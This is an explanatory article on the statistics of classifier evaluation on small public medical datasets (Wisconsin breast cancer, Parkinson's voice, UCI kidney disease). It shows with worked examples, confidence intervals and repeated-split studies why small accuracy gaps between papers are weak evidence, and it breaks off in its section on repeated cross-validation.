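# Why accuracy comparisons between papers on small clinical datasets are weak evidence of improvement

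## The datasets and how an accuracy figure is produced

A classifier is a computer program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into classes, such as "malignant" and "benign". Hundreds of papers have tested medical classifiers on the same few files of patient data. The files are free to download and have only 195 to 699 rows, so trying a new method takes little effort. Each paper's main result is usually a single number, the classifier's accuracy, which is the percentage of tested cases it got right. Many authors then add that number to a table of accuracies copied from earlier papers and rank the methods by accuracy.

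*Improving Chronic Kidney Disease Detection Efficiency* (2025) is a typical example. Its comparison table lists seven earlier results on a public dataset of 400 people, with accuracies from 85.5% to 98.61%, alongside its own result of 98.75%. The new method is a tuned version of CatBoost, an algorithm that combines many decision trees, and the paper concludes that it outperforms most existing methods. Its accuracy is 0.14 percentage points higher than the best earlier result. Even if both papers tested on all 400 people, one person would account for 0.25 points, so the improvement would amount to about half a person.

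Whether a gap like that reflects a difference between the methods depends on which people were in the dataset, which of them each paper tested, and how each paper processed the data beforehand.

### The four files

The oldest file contains the cases of one doctor, William Wolberg of the University of Wisconsin Hospitals in Madison. Each row is one fine needle aspirate, a small sample of cells and fluid drawn from a breast lump through a thin needle. *Wisconsin Breast Cancer Database (WBCD)* (Wolberg, 1991) describes how he graded nine features of the cells by eye, including clump thickness, uniformity of cell size and mitoses (dividing cells), from 1 for normal to 10 for most abnormal. A biopsy established each malignant diagnosis. Patients with benign lumps could choose between a biopsy and periodic examination.

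The rows arrived in eight batches between January 1989 and November 1991, the first with 367 cases and the rest with 17 to 86 each. Wolberg's *Wisconsin Breast Cancer Database* (1991) lists 699 samples in total, 458 benign and 241 malignant, and 16 of them lack one value. The University of California, Irvine (UCI) has distributed the file through its public dataset archive since 1992. The archive's entry, *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original)* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 1992), also offers data files from the later Wisconsin collections, so the datasets are easy to confuse.

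One of those later collections, the diagnostic Wisconsin file, comes from the same hospital but has different features, because Wolberg, W. Nick Street and Olvi Mangasarian replaced the doctor's grades with measurements from digital images. An operator roughly traced 10 to 20 cell nuclei with a mouse, and a program moved each outline to the exact border of the nucleus. Their paper *Nuclear feature extraction for breast tumor diagnosis* (1993) describes the ten quantities the program then computed for every nucleus, such as radius, texture and smoothness. For each image, the file gives each quantity's mean, standard error and "worst" value (the average of the three largest), which makes 30 features. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995) contains 569 rows, one per patient, with no missing values. Of these patients, 357 had benign lumps and 212 had cancer.

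The third file contains data from voice recordings. Parkinson's disease often impairs control of the voice, and in *Suitability of dysphonia measurements for telemonitoring of Parkinson's disease*, Little, McSharry and colleagues looked for acoustic measures that would reveal it. They recorded 31 people, 23 of them with the disease, each holding a single vowel in a sound-treated booth. Each of the 195 rows is one recording, with about six per person, so the rows do not represent separate patients. OpenML's *parkinsons* (2015), a copy of the file on a dataset-sharing platform, has 147 recordings from people with Parkinson's and 48 from healthy people. Its 22 features include jitter (variation in pitch from one vocal cycle to the next), shimmer (the same for loudness) and several measures of noise and irregularity.

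Less is on record about the kidney dataset. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Chronic Kidney Disease* (2015) credits it to L. Rubini, P. Soundarapandian and P. Eswaran, and states only that the data came from a hospital and were collected over nearly two months. The 400 rows cover 250 people with chronic kidney disease and 150 without. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) treats 11 of the 24 features as numeric, including age, serum creatinine and hemoglobin, and 13 as categorical, including hypertension, appetite and the grade of albumin. Some values are missing.

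The features may make this last task easier than it looks. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease largely from the kidneys' filtration rate and from albumin in the urine (Van de Putte and Speeckaert, 2026, *Applications of Machine Learning for Early Diagnosis and Prognosis*), and they normally estimate the filtration rate from serum creatinine. Creatinine and albumin are both columns in the file, so some of a classifier's inputs are closely related to the diagnostic criteria. This probably helps to explain why so many different methods score in the high nineties on this dataset.

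### From one row to a percentage

One row in the original Wisconsin file has clump thickness 8, cell size 4, cell shape 4, marginal adhesion 5, epithelial cell size 4, bare nuclei 7, bland chromatin 7, normal nucleoli 8, and mitoses 2. These cells looked fairly abnormal, but the recorded class is benign.

**Cleaning.** The researcher first decides how to handle missing values, odd values and columns with different scales. The row above has no missing values, but it may still be removed. Wolberg reported a simple rule for separating the two classes that was fitted without 17 of the 699 rows. Sixteen of them lacked a value, and the other was this row, which was excluded as an outlier.

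**Splitting.** The researcher next decides which rows the classifier will learn from, the *training set*, and which to hold back for measuring accuracy, the *test set*. The simplest arrangement is a *single split*, which divides the file once. *Performance Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms in Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2025) follows a common procedure, cleaning the kidney file and then putting 80% of it (320 people) in the training set and 20% (80 people) in the test set. The same proportions would give a test set of 137 from the 683 complete rows of the original Wisconsin file. If the researcher keeps the benign row with the alarming grades, it would have a one in five chance of being in that test set.

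The main alternative is *k-fold cross-validation*. The researcher divides the data into k parts, often ten, trains the model on all but one, and tests it on the part left out, repeating this until each part has been the test set once. Every row therefore counts towards the result. In *repeated cross-validation*, the researcher runs the whole procedure several times with new random divisions. Reported accuracy can differ noticeably between held-out testing and cross-validation. *Divulging Patterns*, a review of breast cancer classifiers by Saleem, Umair and colleagues (2025), cites one study in which a neural network combined with a genetic algorithm reached 98% on Wisconsin data with held-out cases and 99.7% with cross-validation. Both results appear under the same method name, yet they differ by 1.7 points, more than ten times the gap in the kidney table.

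**Training.** The algorithm adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit the labels of the training rows as closely as it can. In Wolberg's rule, these numbers include a weight for each of the nine grades. The rule multiplies the grades, in the order given above, by the weights 3, 0, 2, 2, 0, 2, 2, 1 and 3, adds the results, and classifies the sample as malignant if the total is 50 or more. (The weights are rounded from those produced by a linear program, a standard optimization technique.) More elaborate classifiers have many more numbers and can draw curved boundaries between the classes. Researchers also choose which algorithm to train, and they often train several. The 2025 kidney study with the 80/20 split trained eight.

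**Tuning.** Most algorithms also have settings that training does not fix, such as how strongly to penalize errors on the training rows. Researchers try a range of values and keep the ones that score best. They may also search over features. Little and colleagues reduced their voice measures to ten, then tried all 1,023 possible combinations of those ten while also searching over classifier settings. The choice of rows used to compute the scores in this search matters a good deal. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* selected and froze its finalist models before evaluating them on the held-out rows, so that those rows could not affect the choice.

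**Predicting.** The trained classifier receives the features of a test row without the label. For the row above, Wolberg's rule gives

3×8 + 0×4 + 2×4 + 2×5 + 0×4 + 2×7 + 2×7 + 1×8 + 3×2 = 84.

That is far above 50, so the answer is "malignant", and it is wrong.

*Accuracy* is the number of correct answers divided by the number of rows tested. In a test set of 137 rows, each wrong answer lowers it by 0.73 percentage points. Wolberg's rounded rule was right on 665 of the 682 rows that remained after cleaning, or 97.5%. Restoring the outlying row without changing the rule lowers the figure to 97.4%, so one defensible decision about a single row changes the first decimal place. The 97.5% was also measured on the same rows used to set the weights, with no separate test set, so it shows how well the rule fits those patients but is weak evidence of how well it would work on new ones.

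The version of the data, the cleaning, the split, the tuning and the way accuracy is calculated together make up the *evaluation protocol*. Two papers can use datasets with the same name and differ in all of these choices.

### Two kinds of error

Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, so medical papers often also report sensitivity and specificity. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the classifier identifies as having it, and *specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it identifies as not having it.

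*Computerized Diagnosis of Breast Fine-Needle Aspirates* (Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian, 1997) reports a later test of the Wisconsin image system's finished classifier on 192 new samples, 63 malignant and 129 benign. The classifier missed one malignant sample and wrongly flagged three benign ones. Its sensitivity was therefore 62/63 (98.4%), its specificity was 126/129 (97.7%), and its accuracy was 188/192 (97.9%).

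The three figures are tied together by the mix of patients:

accuracy = (share with the disease × sensitivity) + (share without it × specificity).

If a classifier's sensitivity and specificity differ, its accuracy will change when the proportion of patients with the condition changes, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

The class mix also sets the floor for judging accuracy. Ignoring every feature and always predicting the more common class gives an accuracy equal to that class's share of the cases. This is the *majority baseline*, and its values for the full files are as follows.

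| File | Rows | Commoner class | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, original | 699 | 458 benign | 65.5% |
| Wisconsin, diagnostic | 569 | 357 benign | 62.7% |
| Oxford Parkinson's voice | 195 | 147 Parkinson's | 75.4% |
| UCI kidney | 400 | 250 with the disease | 62.5% |

An accuracy of 80% would thus be 17.5 points better than always choosing the larger class on the kidney file, but less than five points better on the voice file. Always answering "Parkinson's" on the voice file gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, which is one reason to report both figures alongside accuracy. Little and colleagues called 75.4% the "null" rate and remarked that a combination of measures has no practical use if its accuracy is not significantly above that rate. Two of their acoustic measures, used alone, scored exactly 75.4%.

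### The creators' own figures, and the room above them

The first published result on the original Wisconsin data dates from 1990, when the file had only 369 rows. Wolberg records that he and Mangasarian got 93.5% accuracy when they fitted separating planes to half of the cases and tested on the other half, and 95.9% when they fitted to two thirds and tested on the remaining third. Each figure came from one trial. The first corresponds to about 12 errors among some 184 cases, and the second to about 5 among 123. The second classifier had more training data and one more pair of planes, and it was tested on fewer and different cases, so the difference in accuracy cannot be attributed to a single cause, even though the same team produced both figures.

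For the diagnostic file, Street and colleagues reported 97% in 1993 by ten-fold cross-validation, using one plane and three of the 30 features. They presented this as an improvement on the best diagnostic results in the medical literature. Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian (1995) reported 97.5% by repeated ten-fold cross-validation in *Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer (WDBC)*. The team had found the three features by exhaustively searching sets of one to four features and one to three planes.

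Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian went on to test their system on new patients, a kind of result that few comparison tables include. *Machine learning techniques to diagnose breast cancer from image-processed nuclear features* reported 54 correct diagnoses out of 54. By November 1995 the system had diagnosed 176 consecutive new patients without an error, and the 1997 paper reported 188 correct out of 192. The last two results are hard to reconcile if they describe one continuous series, since all four errors would have to fall among the final 16 patients. Perhaps the team counted borderline cases differently at first. Either way, 97.9% on new samples is close to the 97.5% that cross-validation had projected, which is good evidence that the original figure was sound for this clinic. Wolberg and colleagues noted that they had validated the system for one investigator at one institution.

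On the voice file, Little and colleagues reached 91.4% accuracy with four measures and a support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. They estimated this by bootstrap resampling, drawing random samples from the data with replacement 50 times, and gave a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 4.4 points. Sensitivity was 91.1% and specificity 92.3%. On the same recordings, OpenML lists an error rate of 7.7%, or 92.3% accuracy, for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar recording. This is slightly higher than the creators' result but well within their confidence interval. The repository's entry for the kidney file includes no accuracy from its creators.

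Recent figures are only slightly higher, because the earlier ones were already close to 100%. The studies that Saleem and colleagues collected in October 2025 report accuracies from 94% to 99.85% on the original Wisconsin file and from 95.61% to 99.47% on the diagnostic one. For kidney disease, *NORA* (2025) compares ten methods, which all score between 96.2% and 98.0%. Logistic regression, a decades-old method that weights and adds up the features much as Wolberg's rule does, scores 96.9%. The paper's own new method scores 98.0%, the same as two standard methods. Van de Putte and Speeckaert, reviewing the field in July 2026, cite a neural network with 100% accuracy on the 400-row UCI file, but advise caution because the file is small, heavily reused and no substitute for an independent group of patients.

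These accuracy figures leave few rows misclassified. The creators' 97.5% on the diagnostic file leaves about 14 of 569 patients, so papers from the three decades since could improve on it by at most about 14 patients. On the voice file, 91.4% leaves about 17 recordings, and the 98.75% in the kidney table leaves five of 400 people. In 2022, *Predicting Chronic Kidney Disease Using Hybrid Machine Learning Based on Apache Spark* reported 100% for its own method in a comparison table where two of the earlier papers already had 100%, which left no room for improvement.

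## How the choice of test cases moves a single accuracy figure

A single split tests a model on only a fraction of the file. Holding back 20% of the diagnostic Wisconsin file gives 114 test cases, so each case accounts for 0.88 percentage points of accuracy. The same share gives 80 people in the kidney file, who account for 1.25 points each, and 39 recordings in the voice file, which account for 2.56 points each.

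Accuracy on a test set of 114 cases can take only a few values near 100%. No errors gives 100%, one error gives 99.1%, two give 98.2% and three give 97.4%. A rise from 97.4% to 99.1% therefore means that two more patients were classified correctly.

The kidney results that opened the discussion were 98.75% and an earlier best of 98.61%. One error in 80 test cases gives 98.75%. No whole number of errors in 80 or 400 cases gives 98.61%, but one error in 72 does. If the figures arose this way, each method made a single mistake, and the gap between them comes from the size of the test sets. Either figure could also be an average over several runs.

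### The error of a percentage

Suppose a trained classifier would be right on a share p of all the patients it could ever meet, and the test set is a random sample of n of them. Score each test case 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average score is p. A right answer lies 1 − p away from that average and occurs with probability p, while a wrong one lies p away and occurs with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance, called the variance, is therefore

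p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent cases add up, so the number of right answers has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². Taking the square root gives the *standard error*, the typical distance between measured and true accuracy:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a classifier with a true accuracy of 97.5%, the standard error on 114 test cases is 1.5 percentage points. It is 1.6 points at 98% on 80 kidney patients and 4.5 points at 91.4% on 39 voice recordings. The real error for the voice recordings is larger because several come from the same person and are not independent. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so halving it takes four times as many. Reducing it to half a point at 97.5% accuracy would take 975 test patients, more than any of the four datasets contains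 in total.

The number of errors follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. The 97.5% classifier will make no errors on about one in 18 test sets of 114 cases. On about one in six, it will make five or more errors, for an accuracy of 95.6% or less. A reader who saw 100% in one paper and 95.6% in another would probably conclude that the methods differed in quality, even though the same classifier can produce both figures.

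Real classifiers seem to fit the binomial prediction fairly well. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) resampled the data behind several deep-learning tasks 200 times and compared the spread of the resulting scores with that prediction. The two were close on the three classification tasks. The study also varied other sources of randomness one at a time, such as a neural network's starting weights and the order in which it receives examples. Resampling the data had the largest effect, and the starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance.

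### An interval that stays below 100%

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook version substitutes the measured accuracy for p in the formula and extends 1.96 standard errors either side of that accuracy. For 112 right answers out of 114, it gives 98.2% plus or minus 2.4 points, or 95.8% to 100.7%, although accuracy cannot exceed 100%. For 114 out of 114, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width and implies complete certainty.

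Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe both failures in small tests of language models. The textbook interval extends above 100% whenever the error rate is above zero but below 1/(1 + n/1.96²). For 114 cases, that limit is 3.3%, so this happens with one to three errors. The interval therefore fails for all four of the results listed at the start: 97.4%, 98.2%, 99.1% and 100%.

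The standard (Wald) interval fails because it estimates its own width from the measured accuracy. A lucky test set with few errors therefore raises the accuracy figure and also makes it look more precise. The interval is also symmetric, although the true accuracy can be at most two points above a measured 98% and much further below it. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the nominal 95% interval contains the true value. For a true share of 0.5%, it does so 94.5% of the time with 591 cases but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The formula treats right and wrong answers the same way, so these figures also apply to a classifier with a true accuracy of 99.5%, tested on slightly more cases than the whole diagnostic Wisconsin file contains.

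The *Wilson interval*, which dates from 1927, avoids the problem by working backwards. It goes through the possible values of p and keeps those for which the measured accuracy would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that p and not from the measurement. Solving the resulting quadratic equation for x right answers out of n, with z = 1.96, gives

centre = (x + z²/2) / (n + z²)

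half-width = z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4) / (n + z²).

For 112 correct out of 114, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 93.8% to 99.5%. With z = 1.96 and z² = 3.84, its centre is 113.92/117.84, or 96.7%, and its half-width is 1.96 × √(1.965 + 0.960)/117.84, or 2.8 points.

The centre of the Wilson interval lies below the measured 98.2%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains that the formula in effect adds about four imaginary cases to the sample, half classified correctly and half incorrectly. These cases pull the estimate towards 50% when n is small and matter little when n is large. In Anglin's simulations, the textbook interval and the basic bootstrap were the least accurate methods, and Wilson's was among the better ones. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval for samples of 40 or fewer and find it very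 similar to other good intervals for larger samples. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend it.

| Test set (20% of the file) | Right answers | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, diagnostic | 114 of 114 | 100% | 96.7–100% |
| Wisconsin, diagnostic | 113 of 114 | 99.1% | 95.2–99.8% |
| Wisconsin, diagnostic | 112 of 114 | 98.2% | 93.8–99.5% |
| Wisconsin, diagnostic | 111 of 114 | 97.4% | 92.5–99.1% |
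| UCI kidney | 79 of 80 | 98.75% | 93.3–99.8% |
| Oxford Parkinson's voice | 36 of 39 | 92.3% | 79.7–97.3% |

All four Wisconsin intervals include 97.5%, the accuracy that the file's creators reported in 1995. Even a perfect score on 114 patients is therefore compatible with no improvement since then. On the voice file, a score of 92.3% is compatible with a true accuracy only about four points above the majority baseline of 75.4%.

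A recent comparison on the diagnostic file shows how few patients can lie behind a visible gap. Aziz (2026), in *Predicting Breast Cancer Malignancy from Diagnostic Imaging Features*, trained logistic regression and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees, here 300) on 75% of the file and tested both on the other 143 patients. Logistic regression reached 98.6% and the random forest 95.8%. Those figures correspond to 141 and 137 right answers, so the 2.8 points are four patients. The Wilson intervals are 95.0% to 99.6% and 91.1% to 98.1%, which overlap for most of their length. (Overlap does not settle the matter, because both classifiers faced the same 143 people and a paired comparison would use that fact.)

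Aziz's split kept the proportions of the two classes, so the test set had 53 malignant and 90 benign cases. The paper gives a recall (sensitivity) of 0.989 for logistic regression and 0.978 for the random forest. These match 89 and 88 out of 90, so the calculation treated benign as the condition to detect. Together with the accuracies, they imply that logistic regression missed one of the 53 cancers and the random forest missed four. Three women's samples therefore account for most of the gap in accuracy. If two of those three had been in the training set, the accuracies would have been much closer.

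### What else changes with a new split

The Wilson interval accounts for how one trained classifier's score varies across different samples of test patients. Splitting the data again also changes the training cases, and therefore the classifier. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) expresses the variance of a single-split score as the sum of two parts. *Evaluation noise* is the variation of a given classifier's score around its true accuracy, caused by testing on a limited number of cases. The binomial formula covers only this part. *Training instability* is the variation in true accuracy among classifiers trained on different samples.

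In a small file, every case used for testing is one fewer for training. Suppose, as a simplification, that every classifier gets the same 14 or so patients in the diagnostic file wrong as the creators' classifier did, and gets everyone else right. A random test set of 114 will contain 2.8 of these patients on average. In about 4% of splits it will contain none, and the classifier will score 100%. In another 4% or so it will contain six or more, and the classifier will score 94.7% or less.

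Patients who are hard to classify and are not in the test set are in the training set, where they can make the problem look more difficult than it is. A split that makes the classifier look better in testing therefore tends to make it look worse in training, and vice versa. Experiments on clinical data show this pattern clearly.

### Experiments that repeated the split

Several teams have split one clinical dataset repeatedly, changing the *random seed* each time. The seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, so it determines which patients go into the test set. Most of the teams measured the *area under the curve* (AUC) instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

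*Radiomics machine learning study with a small sample size* (An, Park and colleagues, 2021) used measurements from brain scans of 258 people with meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain, to tell 163 low-grade tumours from 95 high-grade ones. The team randomly split the patients 1,000 times into 70% for training and 30% for testing, keeping the proportions of the two grades constant. For each split, they tuned and trained the same type of linear model, estimated its AUC by five-fold cross-validation within the training set, and then measured the AUC on the test set.

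Across trials, the test AUC averaged 0.799, with a standard deviation of 0.045. In one trial, cross-validation gave 0.882 and the test set 0.667. In another, cross-validation gave 0.709 and the test set 0.911. Both trials used the same patients, algorithm and code, but a paper based on the first would have reported a promising model that failed on new patients, while a paper based on the second would have reported an excellent model. An and colleagues picked these trials to illustrate large mismatches, so the standard deviation is a better guide to an ordinary split. Roughly a third of splits would still fall more than 0.045 from the average.

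To see what went wrong in such trials, the team repeated a few with only two features, the sphericity and flatness of the tumour, and plotted the patients. In one trial, the line that separated the two grades well among the training patients left many test patients on the wrong side. The model scored 0.797 in cross-validation but 0.550 on the test set, which is little better than guessing. It had learned a real pattern in the training patients that, by chance, did not hold in the test patients.

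Results were steadier on an easier task, telling 109 glioblastomas (aggressive brain tumours) from 58 metastases, where the average test AUC was 0.928 with a standard deviation of 0.038. When the team discarded half of the patients, the standard deviation rose to 0.072. Halving the test set should alone raise it by a factor of about 1.4, to 0.054. The rest of the increase probably reflects the smaller training sets, which produced weaker and less stable models. The average AUC also fell, to 0.879.

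Singh, Pencina and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of train/test sample regimen on performance estimate stability of machine learning*, did a similar experiment in cardiology, with 100 seeds and four algorithms. Their smaller dataset had 681 patients with complete records, and the task was to predict who, after a heart scan, would need a procedure to restore blood flow. With 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing, the AUC ranged from 0.726 to 0.853 for logistic regression and from 0.687 to 0.850 for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier.

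Singh and colleagues found that the best and worst splits differed significantly for every algorithm. That test overstates the case, since the highest and lowest of 100 results will often differ "significantly" by chance alone, but the ranges are still informative. For logistic regression, the AUC range shrank from 0.127 to 0.078 on their larger dataset of 2,691 patients. Four times as many patients should halve the range, other things being equal, but only 19% of the larger group had the outcome of interest, which makes the AUC harder to estimate precisely.

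The clearest example of training and test performance moving in opposite directions is a mammography study, *Classification performance bias between training and test sets* (Hou, Lo and colleagues, 2024). The team's earlier models had done better on their test set than in training, and the team wanted to know why. The data came from 700 women with ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The task was to predict which of them would turn out at surgery to have invasive cancer, as 114 did. The team reshuffled the data 50 times according to the methods section (the abstract gives 40), each time drawing 400 women for training and 300 for testing.

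For logistic regression on features of the mammogram, the test AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.73. The splits with the highest training AUC had the lowest test AUC. This relation accounted for 74% to 80% of the variation, depending on which features the model used. Support vector machines showed no such pattern, but their test AUCs varied even more, from 0.50 to 0.72.

Keeping the training and test groups similar did not eliminate the spread in results. Hou and colleagues kept the share of invasive cancers equal in both groups and checked the balance of age and lesion size. Fewer than ten splits had a significant imbalance in either, and excluding those splits would not have narrowed the spread. Reshuffling also changed the models' ranking, and the model the team had earlier published as the best no longer came first.

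A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in the radiologic assessment of ductal carcinoma in situ*, discusses this experiment and warns that datasets with fewer than 500 to 700 cases of the disease often yield highly variable AUCs. The total can mislead, however, because the smaller class limits the precision of sensitivity and AUC estimates. A test set of 300 women contained only 49 with invasive cancer. In an extreme example, *Causality-Guided Machine Learning for Retinoblastoma Survival Prediction* (2026) used ten seeds to rerun an earlier paper's survival model for a rare childhood eye cancer. The validation sets contained between 5 and 13 events, and the concordance index, a counterpart of AUC for survival times, ranged from 0.79 to 0.95.

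Careful tuning does not remove this variation. In *Variation in prediction accuracy due to randomness in data division*, Goto (2024) used another small and heavily used public dataset, the records of 768 Pima women in Arizona, 268 of whom had diabetes. Goto trained 33,600 models with 12 algorithms and 100 random seeds, and scored them by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct. Without tuning, logistic regression scored between 0.55 and 0.75, a range of 0.20. With six tuning methods, the range was still 0.18 to 0.21.

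The choice of test cases also affects the measured accuracy of newer algorithms. *Comparison of Internal Validation Strategies for Estimating Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) predicted one-year mortality in liver cancer with a random forest and two more recent tree-based methods, XGBoost and CatBoost, and repeated the procedure for six splits, each with 20% of patients for testing. The AUC ranged from 0.731 to 0.892 for the random forest, from 0.658 to 0.862 for XGBoost and from 0.673 to 0.892 for CatBoost. The original split used seed 42, which many programmers use out of habit, and its results were near the top of the range for all three methods.

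All three did well on the same split, which suggests that its test patients were easy cases. In *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026), a study from outside medicine, the leading methods' accuracies also tended to rise and fall together over five splits, and no method was best on every split. The top-ranked method's accuracy varied by 5.1 points, from 83.8% to 88.9%. The differences between the leading methods' averages were no larger than this variation between splits.

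### The same experiment on the Wisconsin files

Patgiri, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning*, ran several classifiers 100 times each on random splits of the diagnostic file. The support vector machine scored between 92.4% and 99.4%, and the neural network between 87.1% and 99.4%. These percentages match a test set of 171 patients, or 30% of the file, so the support vector machine made between one and 13 errors, and the neural network between one and 22.

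Test sampling alone can explain the support vector machine's seven-point range. With 171 test cases and a true accuracy of around 95%, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the highest and lowest of 100 such scores typically differ by about five standard errors, or about eight points. The neural network's range was more than 12 points, which suggests that its training was also unstable.

The 100 runs also show that a method's best score is a poor guide to its typical performance. The neural network tied for the highest single result, 99.4%, but averaged only 93.3%. The random forest had the highest average, 95.5%, although its best run was slightly below 99.4%. A researcher who chose the split after seeing the results could have made the neural network look better than the random forest.

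*Interpretable Machine Learning for Self-Service High-Risk Decision-Making* (Recaido and Kovalerchuk, 2022) reports the highest and lowest fold accuracies from ten-fold cross-validation on the 683 complete rows of the original Wisconsin file. Each fold has 68 or 69 rows, so one error lowers its accuracy by about 1.5 points. The eight classifiers had average accuracies between 94.7% and 97.2%. One of them, a neural network, scored 89.8% on its worst fold and 100% on its best. If the paper had used a single split that happened to match one of these two folds, it could have reported either figure.

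They then tried to build the hardest possible split. Using a plot of the data, they found a region where benign and malignant samples overlapped heavily, and put 68 samples from it into the test set. The eight classifiers now scored between 79.4% and 86.7%. Logistic regression's average accuracy of 96.8% corresponds to about 22 errors in the whole file, but it made 14 errors on this tenth alone. Part of the drop comes from training, because the classifiers had to learn without these samples from the region of overlap.

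The ranking of the methods also changed. The nearest-neighbour classifier had the highest average in cross-validation, 97.2%, but got 82.3% on the hard split. Naive Bayes, sixth of the eight in cross-validation, came first on the hard split with 86.7%. These results show that a small number of rows is responsible for most of the errors on this file, and that the ranking depends on whether those rows are in the training set or the test set. A random split would almost never be this unfavourable, so the figures don't measure typical variation.

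More recently, AL-Hurdi and Mohsen (2025) varied the seed on the original file for a different purpose in *Using an Adaptive Linear Support Vector Machine Algorithm for Predicting Breast Cancer*. They tried seeds 1 to 10 with test sets of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and report that the seed affected performance. But they recorded the best result and the average of the best three, which show the top of the spread and not its width.

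### The case for one split fixed in advance

A single split is still valid if the researcher fixes it before seeing any results, trains on one part and tests once on the other, because the test patients then have no influence on the classifier. Chance may raise or lower the score, but not systematically in either direction. Eve and colleagues state formally that, for a finished classifier and a random test set of any size, the expected score equals the true performance. Two errors in 114 is therefore an unbiased but imprecise estimate of that classifier's performance.

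With large test sets, the imprecision hardly matters. At 97.5% accuracy and 10,000 test cases, the standard error is 0.16 percentage points, so a single split will distinguish most methods that differ enough to matter. It is also reasonable to give every method the same fixed test set, so that all of them face the same cases. Bouthillier and colleagues accept that reasoning but object that methods should be compared on the wider population, about which one test set gives limited information.

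The strongest result on any of the four files came from a test of this kind, in which the Wisconsin team correctly diagnosed 188 of 192 new samples. The Wilson interval for that accuracy is 94.8% to 99.2%, which would contain most of the accuracies that later papers have presented as improvements on one another.

The remedy for an honest single split is to print the confidence interval next to the score. A reader who sees "98.2% (93.8% to 99.5%)" is unlikely to treat a rival's 99.1% as a clear improvement. Some intervals will still miss the average over many splits, and a few dozen misses are expected in 1,000 trials. In the two extreme meningioma trials, the test AUCs were 0.667 (95% interval 0.539 to 0.796) and 0.911 (0.847 to 0.976). Neither interval includes 0.799, the average over all 1,000 splits.

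The interval also describes the accuracy of only one trained classifier. A hospital would want to know this before using that classifier, but most papers are about methods, and claims about a method also cover the classifiers it would produce from other training data. A single split produces only one classifier, so it gives no indication of how much those classifiers would differ.

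## What cross-validation and repeated runs can and cannot settle

Cross-validation uses more of a small file for both testing and training than a single split does. On the diagnostic Wisconsin file, ten-fold cross-validation tests on all 569 patients, in folds of about 57, while a single 80/20 split tests on 114. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 97%, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.72 percentage points with cross-validation and 1.6 points with the single split. Each classifier also trains on about 512 patients, compared with 455 in the single split.

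If every classifier got the same 14 patients wrong, as in the earlier simplification, the score from a single split would depend on how many of them landed in the test set. Cross-validation tests all 14 however the researcher divides the data, so it would always give 555 right answers out of 569, or 97.5%.

But the count of 14 errors is partly luck. If the classifier errs on 2.5% of all the patients the clinic might see, a second sample of 569 would typically produce between 10 and 18 errors, giving a cross-validated accuracy between 96.8% and 98.2%. Changing the folds cannot remove this uncertainty, because every split uses the same 569 patients.

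This level of precision is still enough to settle some questions. An accuracy of 97% on 569 patients has a 95% Wilson interval of 95.3% to 98.1%, far above the 62.7% from always predicting the majority class. A large improvement would also be detectable. The highest accuracy for this file in Saleem and colleagues' review, 99.47%, would be three errors in 569, with an interval of 98.5% to 99.8%. The interval for the creators' 97.5% is 95.9% to 98.5%, so the two intervals barely touch. If both figures came from the same cross-validation procedure, with nothing tuned on the test cases, this gap of 11 patients would be fairly good evidence of a better method. A gap of half a point, or about three patients, would be very weak evidence.

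### Which accuracy it estimates

Ten-fold cross-validation produces ten classifiers, but a hospital would normally use another one, which the researcher trains afterwards on the whole dataset. The cross-validated accuracy could be an estimate of that final classifier's accuracy, or of the average accuracy of the classifiers the method would produce from many different samples of patients.

In *Cross-validation: What Does It Estimate and How Well Does It Do It?*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved that for linear models fitted by ordinary least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to different training sets from the same population, rather than the error of the particular model fitted. In this case, if a team happens to collect an unrepresentative group of patients and the method learns a worse rule from them than it usually would, the cross-validated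 score does not reflect the rule's lower quality.

The proof covers only one kind of model, so the result may not hold for a random forest or a neural network. But for a paper that makes claims about a method, the average is the more useful quantity to estimate.

Each of the ten classifiers was trained on 90% of the dataset, so their scores estimate the method's accuracy with 512 patients. It would probably do slightly better with all 569.

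### What repetition removes

With real classifiers, a borderline patient may come out right under one division of the file and wrong under another. Repeated cross-validation averages over this. The variance of an average over R repeats has two parts:

variance = (variance from the sample of patients) + (variance from the division) / R.

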